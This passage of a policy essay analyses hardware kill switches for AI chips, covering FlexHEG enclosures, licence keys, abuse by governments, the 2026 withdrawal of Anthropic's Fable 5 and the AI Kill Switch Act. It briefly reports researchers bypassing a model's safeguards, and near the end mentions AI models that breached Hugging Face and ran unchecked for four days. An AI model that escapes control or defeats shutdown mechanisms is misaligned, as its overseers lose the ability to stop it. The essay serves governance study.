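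Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A remote shutdown would instead work through the processor's rules. The processor would accept new rules only if the right parties signed them, and those parties could range from the chip's owner to a group of governments. It could also stop the chip if the owner failed to install updates on time, for example every three months.

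Three months is far too long for an emergency. Davidad wants rules that could change about every ten minutes, partly to allow a response to an AI catastrophe. Satellites could broadcast them to data centres that let signals in but not out. An owner could block the broadcast, though, so the chip would have to stop soon after missing an update. A brief fault in the broadcast system would then stop every chip that relied on it.

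FlexHEG's designers also want outsiders to be able to check it, so they would publish the guarantee processor's design for experts to compare with scans of randomly chosen chips. Davidad insists that the authorities should have no secret way to stop an owner's work. This does more than Petrie's 2024 licence to address Nvidia's complaints about backdoors, but the owner still couldn't turn the mechanism off.

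Physical protection is the least certain part of a kill switch. Davidad thinks engineers can eliminate exploitable bugs from software, but is less sure about securing hardware against physical attack. He divides the design into six components and says not all of them are solved. Existing secure enclosures protect small devices that produce little heat, whereas Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure to cool the chip, and every opening is a possible weakness. Repairs are also difficult, because a technician who opens the enclosure is hard to tell from an intruder. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open it.

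The best comparison is with the small security processors that banks and governments use to protect secret keys. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers broke an older IBM device. The makers of the four reveal little about how they work, and FlexHEG's commitment to openness would rule out that secrecy.

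Much of FlexHEG's appeal comes from encrypting a model's weights so that the model can run only on approved devices. With an open-weight model, whose weights are already public, FlexHEG can only limit or stop the chip.

### Time, money and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne think an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. The enclosure in that version would show signs of tampering but would not disable the chip.

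Deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to fit to existing machines. If chipmakers had to build them into new products, Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years for the redesign. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. These timelines start when a manufacturer begins serious work, and none appears to have begun.

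The designers have become more cautious in their claims about security. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* said the devices should withstand tampering even by states. In their 2025 study, Petrie and colleagues keep that aim but warn that early versions may have to compromise on it.

A FlexHEG prototype already existed in 2025, but it only measured a chip's power use. It could provide evidence about what the chip was doing, without the enclosure or the ability to enforce a rule. More recent projects have produced related technology for other purposes:

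- Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company announced in January 2026, encrypts data travelling between all 72 of its AI chips, according to VentureBeat. Earlier systems could protect only small groups of chips, so this removes one obstacle to FlexHEG. But it protects the customer's data and doesn't restrict the customer.
- GUARD, an American defence project, plans a secure graphics processor for use in the field. Northrop Grumman leads it and the University of Maryland looks for weaknesses, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025). In August 2026, a factsheet from MMEC (2026), a microelectronics consortium, still described the prototype as something the project would develop. The army that owns such a chip wants the protection to work, so GUARD could improve enclosures without showing that they can resist their owners.

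Licensed chips haven't advanced much either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) still described CNAS's version as a proposal, more than two and a half years after CNAS published it.

### How ready the experts think it is

Three surveys have assessed these mechanisms or the agreements that would depend on them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues examined which agreements between states could be verified now and which could be verified after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long the technology would take to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

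| Survey | What it rated | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | One version of FlexHEG | Not ready | Design and testing in under two years, then fitting to existing chips |
| Harack and colleagues | Verifying rules on data-centre computing | No | Yes, within five years |
| Harack and colleagues | Verifying an agreement to detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe, within five years |
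| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Off-switches, FlexHEG and remote disablement | Plausible, but no working prototype | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

According to all the surveys, nobody could use these mechanisms today. Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about the next five years, but they rated whether states could check each other's compliance, which is easier than forcing an unwilling owner to stop. Their "maybe" rating for emergencies is closer to what a shutdown would need. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors with access to a data centre can often do the job of technology that isn't ready. That works when governments have agreed to inspections, but not against a smuggler.

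*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends a lower standard than perfect security. Breaking the mechanism should cost companies and criminals more than complying with it, and a state that tampers with its chips should leave evidence. The paper compares this to international nuclear inspections, which aim to detect cheating but can't physically prevent it.

This is a sensible standard for a treaty on training, because a large training run takes months and inspectors may find the evidence before it ends. It suits a model shutdown less well, because the owner could use the model for an attack before an inspector noticed a broken seal. The comparison of costs also changes, because a company that wants to avoid paperwork can comply cheaply, while a criminal who complies has to give up the model. A criminal would therefore gain from breaking the switch whenever that costs less than the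 crime would earn.

### When the switch stops the wrong chips

In Petrie's 2025 design, the authority's public key is part of the circuit, which makes the lock hard to repair as well as hard to break. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the matching private key, all the chips would stop when their licences ran out, and nobody could restart them. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup gives attackers another copy to steal. He also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, losing one key would disable only 5% of the chips.

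The authority would need the keys constantly, so it couldn't lock them in a vault. If each of 100,000 chips had 10,000 blocks, and every block needed a new licence daily, the authority would have to sign a billion licences a day, or about 11,600 per second. Petrie suggests keeping the keys in tamper-resistant hardware and requiring several independent parties to approve their use.

Losing FlexHEG's update keys would be more dangerous than losing a licence key. A thief with enough update keys could sign a rule update that stopped every chip, and a chip whose owner refused the update would eventually stop anyway.

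An honest mistake could do the same damage. If a new rule wrongly blocked ordinary work, owners couldn't keep the old version indefinitely. They could test each update on a few machines and report problems if they had three months to install it, but with a ten-minute deadline, a faulty update would reach every chip before anyone had tested it. A mistake in Petrie's blocks would be worse because it would be permanent.

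Petrie and Aarne consider guarding against both theft and error with a basic set of rules that nobody could revoke. An owner could always fall back on it and run the chip at reduced speed, whatever happened to the keys or the updates. They point out that nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the owner's cooperation. Someone running a dangerous open-weight model could also use the fallback.

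## Who would hold the keys, and how they could be abused

The harder a kill switch is to break, the more power it gives to whoever controls it. If a regulator can shut down a criminal group's chips by refusing to renew their licences, it can do the same to a newspaper, a foreign hospital or a company that has fallen out with the government. This objection would remain even if engineers solved every technical problem.

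### What each abuse would require

Critics fear four main abuses:

- A government could cut off a rival state, or an ally during a trade dispute. It would need sole control of renewals and a list of which chips are in which country. A chip register designed to catch smugglers would provide that list.
- It could punish a company or a critic by refusing to renew the licences for their chips. It would need to know who owns or rents each chip, and be free to refuse without giving reasons or waiting for a court.
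- It could favour its own models by stopping other people's chips while it kept signing licences for its own. Holding the only signing key would be enough.
- It could turn an emergency power into routine control. Every renewal is a chance to add a condition, such as a report on what the chips are doing. Unless a law limited the conditions, owners would have to accept them or stop work.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

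No government has such a switch yet, but in June 2026 the US government showed how it might use one. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. To comply, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone.

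The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find flaws in software. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known.

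The company later tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight could produce the only attack demonstrated in the report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If so, attackers could still get most of what the order took away by using other models.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Using a model over the internet may also not count as an export, since the user never receives the weights.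 A lawsuit filed on 23 June made that argument.

Some evidence suggests that the government was punishing a critic. The Pentagon had already tried to blacklist Anthropic, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, as TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* recounts. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. However, the complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and by the end of the month the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

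The request to OpenAI makes a simple vendetta less likely, but it fits the fear that controls would gradually be extended. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases, according to 9to5Mac. So an emergency order about one bypass led to continuing duties for later models. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

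### How allies reacted

The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web (2026) reports. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. At the G7 summit the following week, French President Emmanuel Macron discussed ways to give "trusted partners" access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

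Many European politicians concluded that their countries depended too much on the United States. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that other people can unplug the infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

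Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagreed in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have been a reasonable or a clumsy response to a security problem, but wasn't a deliberate kill switch against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the order applied to foreigners everywhere and Americans lost the models too. But Europe's dependence was real either way, and the British request showed how little influence a close ally had.

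### When the lever is a chip

After the June order, a European company could have switched to another supplier or downloaded an open-weight model. Several politicians wanted more support for Mistral, the French AI developer, and the European Union was already planning to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. None of this would help much against a switch in the chips, because the new data centres would probably contain American accelerators, and if the US government controlled the licences, it could stop a French model running on them in France.

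A chip licence would also be easier to target. In June, American customers lost access too, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the US AI industry. If licences named each device, the government could stop chips in one country with much less harm to its own voters, so it would face less pressure at home to back down.

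Commerce also needed Anthropic to carry out the order. The company published its objections the same day and spent the next two weeks negotiating. A licensing authority wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, because the chips stop working if it does nothing. It could also hide that it was punishing someone by blaming a backlog or a technical fault.

Under Petrie's sample licence, an owner of licensed chips could have up to 6.8 days to protest or move work elsewhere, whereas Anthropic's customers lost the models within hours. But the government would have a stronger legal case than it did in June, because advanced chips are physical goods already on its export-control lists.

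### Limits in the AI Kill Switch Act

After the June order, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a clear and fair process. The AI Kill Switch Act, which deals with companies that host models, contains one possible process:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
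2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and notify users where it can.
3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile.
4. The Secretary has five days to answer. If no answer comes, the request has failed.
5. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

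The Secretary must also check that the company complied and send Congress a report on the incident. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

These rules would probably have prevented the June order. Covered incidents include loss of control, interference with a shutdown, and unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They don't include anything that happens in structured testing, and a court would probably describe the work of Amazon's researchers as structured testing.

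However, the Act defines loss of control broadly. A model that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend could qualify without harming anyone. The definition is also a poor fit for deliberate misuse. If a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, the model is doing what its operator intended, so the government would have to argue that the developer's intentions count instead.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, ask who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. They consider all three "dangerously unclear" in lawmakers' plans. The Act does name a decision-maker and define an incident, though loosely. It is also fairly clear what would stop if a company hosting a model were ordered to shut it down. A switch in a chip, however, would stop everything running on the machine, even if the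 order was aimed at one model.

Klaassen and Frazier also cite a September 2026 poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. An official who held a switch could face strong public pressure to use it after a frightening incident, even if stopping chips wouldn't help.

### An appeal from abroad

Under the Act, only the company that receives an order can appeal it. If Congress copied this procedure into a law on chip licences, an order to stop renewing licences might go to Nvidia or the licensing authority, and a chip owner in, say, Malaysia would be unable to appeal. The law would have to give the chip's owner a separate right to challenge the order.

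The 48-hour limit for requesting reconsideration would also be difficult to meet. An order sent from Washington at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in June, as Commerce's letter was, would arrive in Kuala Lumpur at 5:21 a.m. on Saturday. The limit would expire at 5:21 a.m. on Monday, before most offices opened.

An appeal might not keep the chips running either. The Secretary could take until the seventh day to reply, and by then any chip on Petrie's 6.8-day licence would have stopped unless its owner had a spare licence. The U.S. Congress text sets no deadline for the court's decision and doesn't provide for keeping a system running in the meantime. An owner could lose its customers during months of waiting, even if it eventually won.

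The gravest problem is that a licensing authority might let a licence lapse without issuing an order, leaving the owner nothing to appeal against. A law could fix this by treating every refused or late renewal as an order, with written reasons and a right to emergency licences during the appeal. That would protect honest owners, but someone running a dangerous model could appeal just to gain time, so a judge would need a quick way to decide which owners got emergency licences.

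Even a well-drafted American law would give foreign governments no say. Malaysia's government might be willing to act against a dangerous model in its own territory but still object to an American official deciding when Malaysian data centres could run.

### Licences that need several signatures

The power to license chips could be divided among several governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal from FlexHEG's designers for operating licences that need approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen set of governments. The chip would store each government's public key and accept a licence only if it had enough valid signatures.

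*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that this could reduce any single party's control over the switch. That is true of a majority rule but not of a unanimous one. The chip stops unless it receives enough signatures, so requiring more of them makes it easier to stop. If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, the number that must refuse in order to stop a chip is

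*n* − *k* + 1.

The table shows how this works with five governments. The last column assumes that each has a 1% chance of being unable to sign when a licence is due, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | Governments that can keep a chip running against the others' wishes | Chance of an accidental failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
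| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 20 |

If all five keyholders had to sign, any one of them could, by refusing, stop every chip in the scheme, or just the chips of a country it disliked. A government in a trade dispute could use that threat to extract concessions. If only three of the five had to sign, the same government would need two others to refuse with it.

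The choice of governments matters as much as the number. If the five were the United States and four close allies, China would have little reason to regard the scheme as neutral. If China were a member and every signature were necessary, China and the United States could each stop the other's licensed chips. The threat of retaliation might deter both, but a quarrel could also shut down data centres in countries that had no part in it.

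A related idea is to require several parties to sign before a large training run can start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes this as speculative and reports that nobody has built a prototype or settled how to choose the signatories or what to do if one doesn't respond. Plans to make several countries agree before anyone can disable a chip remotely are also still only concepts.

### FlexHEG's shared rules

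FlexHEG, the design that seals a chip in an enclosure with a second processor, would divide the power to write rules. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann says those rules should come from a multilateral decision-making process. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that the design would have its most distinctive advantages in international governance.

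*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to share control in which the processor would accept a new set of rules only if *k* of *n* authorised parties had signed it. No party could change the rules alone, and the owner could read the code before installing it. This would make a secret attack on one company much harder than under a licensing scheme with a single regulator. The parties could still agree to treat some owners worse than others, but they would have to do it openly.

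The report's main concern is that if chips stop working unless they install regular updates, the signatories can make each update a little more restrictive than the last, and owners have to accept it. An irrevocable set of fallback rules could protect owners from this, and would also guard against lost keys and faulty updates. The rules might limit only how many chips could work together.

The designers would choose that limit to prevent large training runs. To stop someone from running the 2.5-bit version of Kimi K3, the limit would have to be below about 11 H100s, which would also block a lot of ordinary work.

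Petrie and colleagues also suggest legal or even constitutional limits on the rules a government could impose. They argue that FlexHEG wouldn't give governments a fundamentally new power, because a determined government could already allow only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and require them to monitor their customers. That is a fair point about a government's power at home, but the United States can't easily order a foreign cloud company to monitor its customers, so a switch in the chip would give it a new power abroad.

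### Buterin's all-or-none signature

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin proposed a scheme meant to make selective punishment impossible. He would first make developers, deployers and users of AI legally liable for harm. If that weren't enough, he would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not consumer hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received signatures from several international bodies every week. The signatures would not name a device, so the same set would work for every machine in the world.

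The bodies holding the keys couldn't refuse signatures to one country while granting them to the rest, because anyone could copy the published signatures and pass them on. They also wouldn't need a register of who owned which chip. A smuggled chip would work as well as a legal one, which would make the scheme useless for export controls but also harder to use against a rival.

The table compares this with licences that name each device.

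| Who signs | Cutting off one country or company | Sparing a government's own chips in a general shutdown | Stopping only the chips that run a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national regulator, for each device | The regulator can do it alone | The regulator can do it alone | Possible, if the regulator knows which chips they are |
| Three of five governments, for each device | Three must refuse | Three must sign | Three must refuse |
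| All five governments, for each device | Any one can do it | All five must sign | Any one can do it |
| Several bodies, for all devices at once | Impossible | Possible only with chips outside the scheme | Impossible |

A government could still build or keep chips without the check for its own use. It could then support a worldwide pause while continuing its own AI work, so the scheme would need inspections as well as signatures.

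The last column shows the drawback of this protection. If the scheme covered 39 million H100-equivalents, the estimated world stock for January 2027, stopping 20 dangerous ones would also stop almost 2 million harmless ones for each dangerous one. The bodies would never do that to catch one criminal group.

Buterin wanted a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025). That might slow AI development in a crisis, but it wouldn't remove a public model, because the chips still running could hold thousands of copies.

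If every signature is required, any one of the bodies could also stop all the hardware by withholding its signature, or threaten to. Its own members would suffer too, which should discourage this. But a country with many chips outside the scheme, as China might have with Huawei's, would lose less than one that relied on Nvidia. A majority rule would prevent one body from causing a shutdown alone, and the signature could still apply to every device or none.

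### Power in a world without a switch

Supporters of a kill switch can reply that having no way to shut down dangerous public models also concentrates power in whoever uses them first. Petrie and colleagues warn that breaking an AI rule might have consequences so great that nobody could punish the offender. The rule would have to prevent the act, because the threat of punishment wouldn't deter it. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, argues that governments need a way to stop several companies' systems at once, and raises the possibility of an international switch.

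This reply is partly persuasive, but it depends on who the first users are. Everyone can download a public model on the same day, so those with the most chips to run it on gain the greatest advantage. According to Epoch AI figures that Nolan cites, the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A group that used a public model to gain lasting power would therefore probably be a government or a large company in one of those countries.

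A switch that the US government alone controlled would mainly restrain others. It wouldn't restrain the government itself, and might not restrain an American company with political allies there. The danger of a decisive first user is therefore a good argument for a switch that rival governments control together, but a poor one for giving a single government control.

A small group with a few servers is less likely to seize lasting power, but it could still do great harm quickly. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) recounts that the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face operated unchecked on the internet for four days. Three governments could hardly investigate an incident like that, agree on the evidence and wait for a licence to expire in under four days. A single regulator could decide faster, but the power to decide alone would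 also let it punish selectively.
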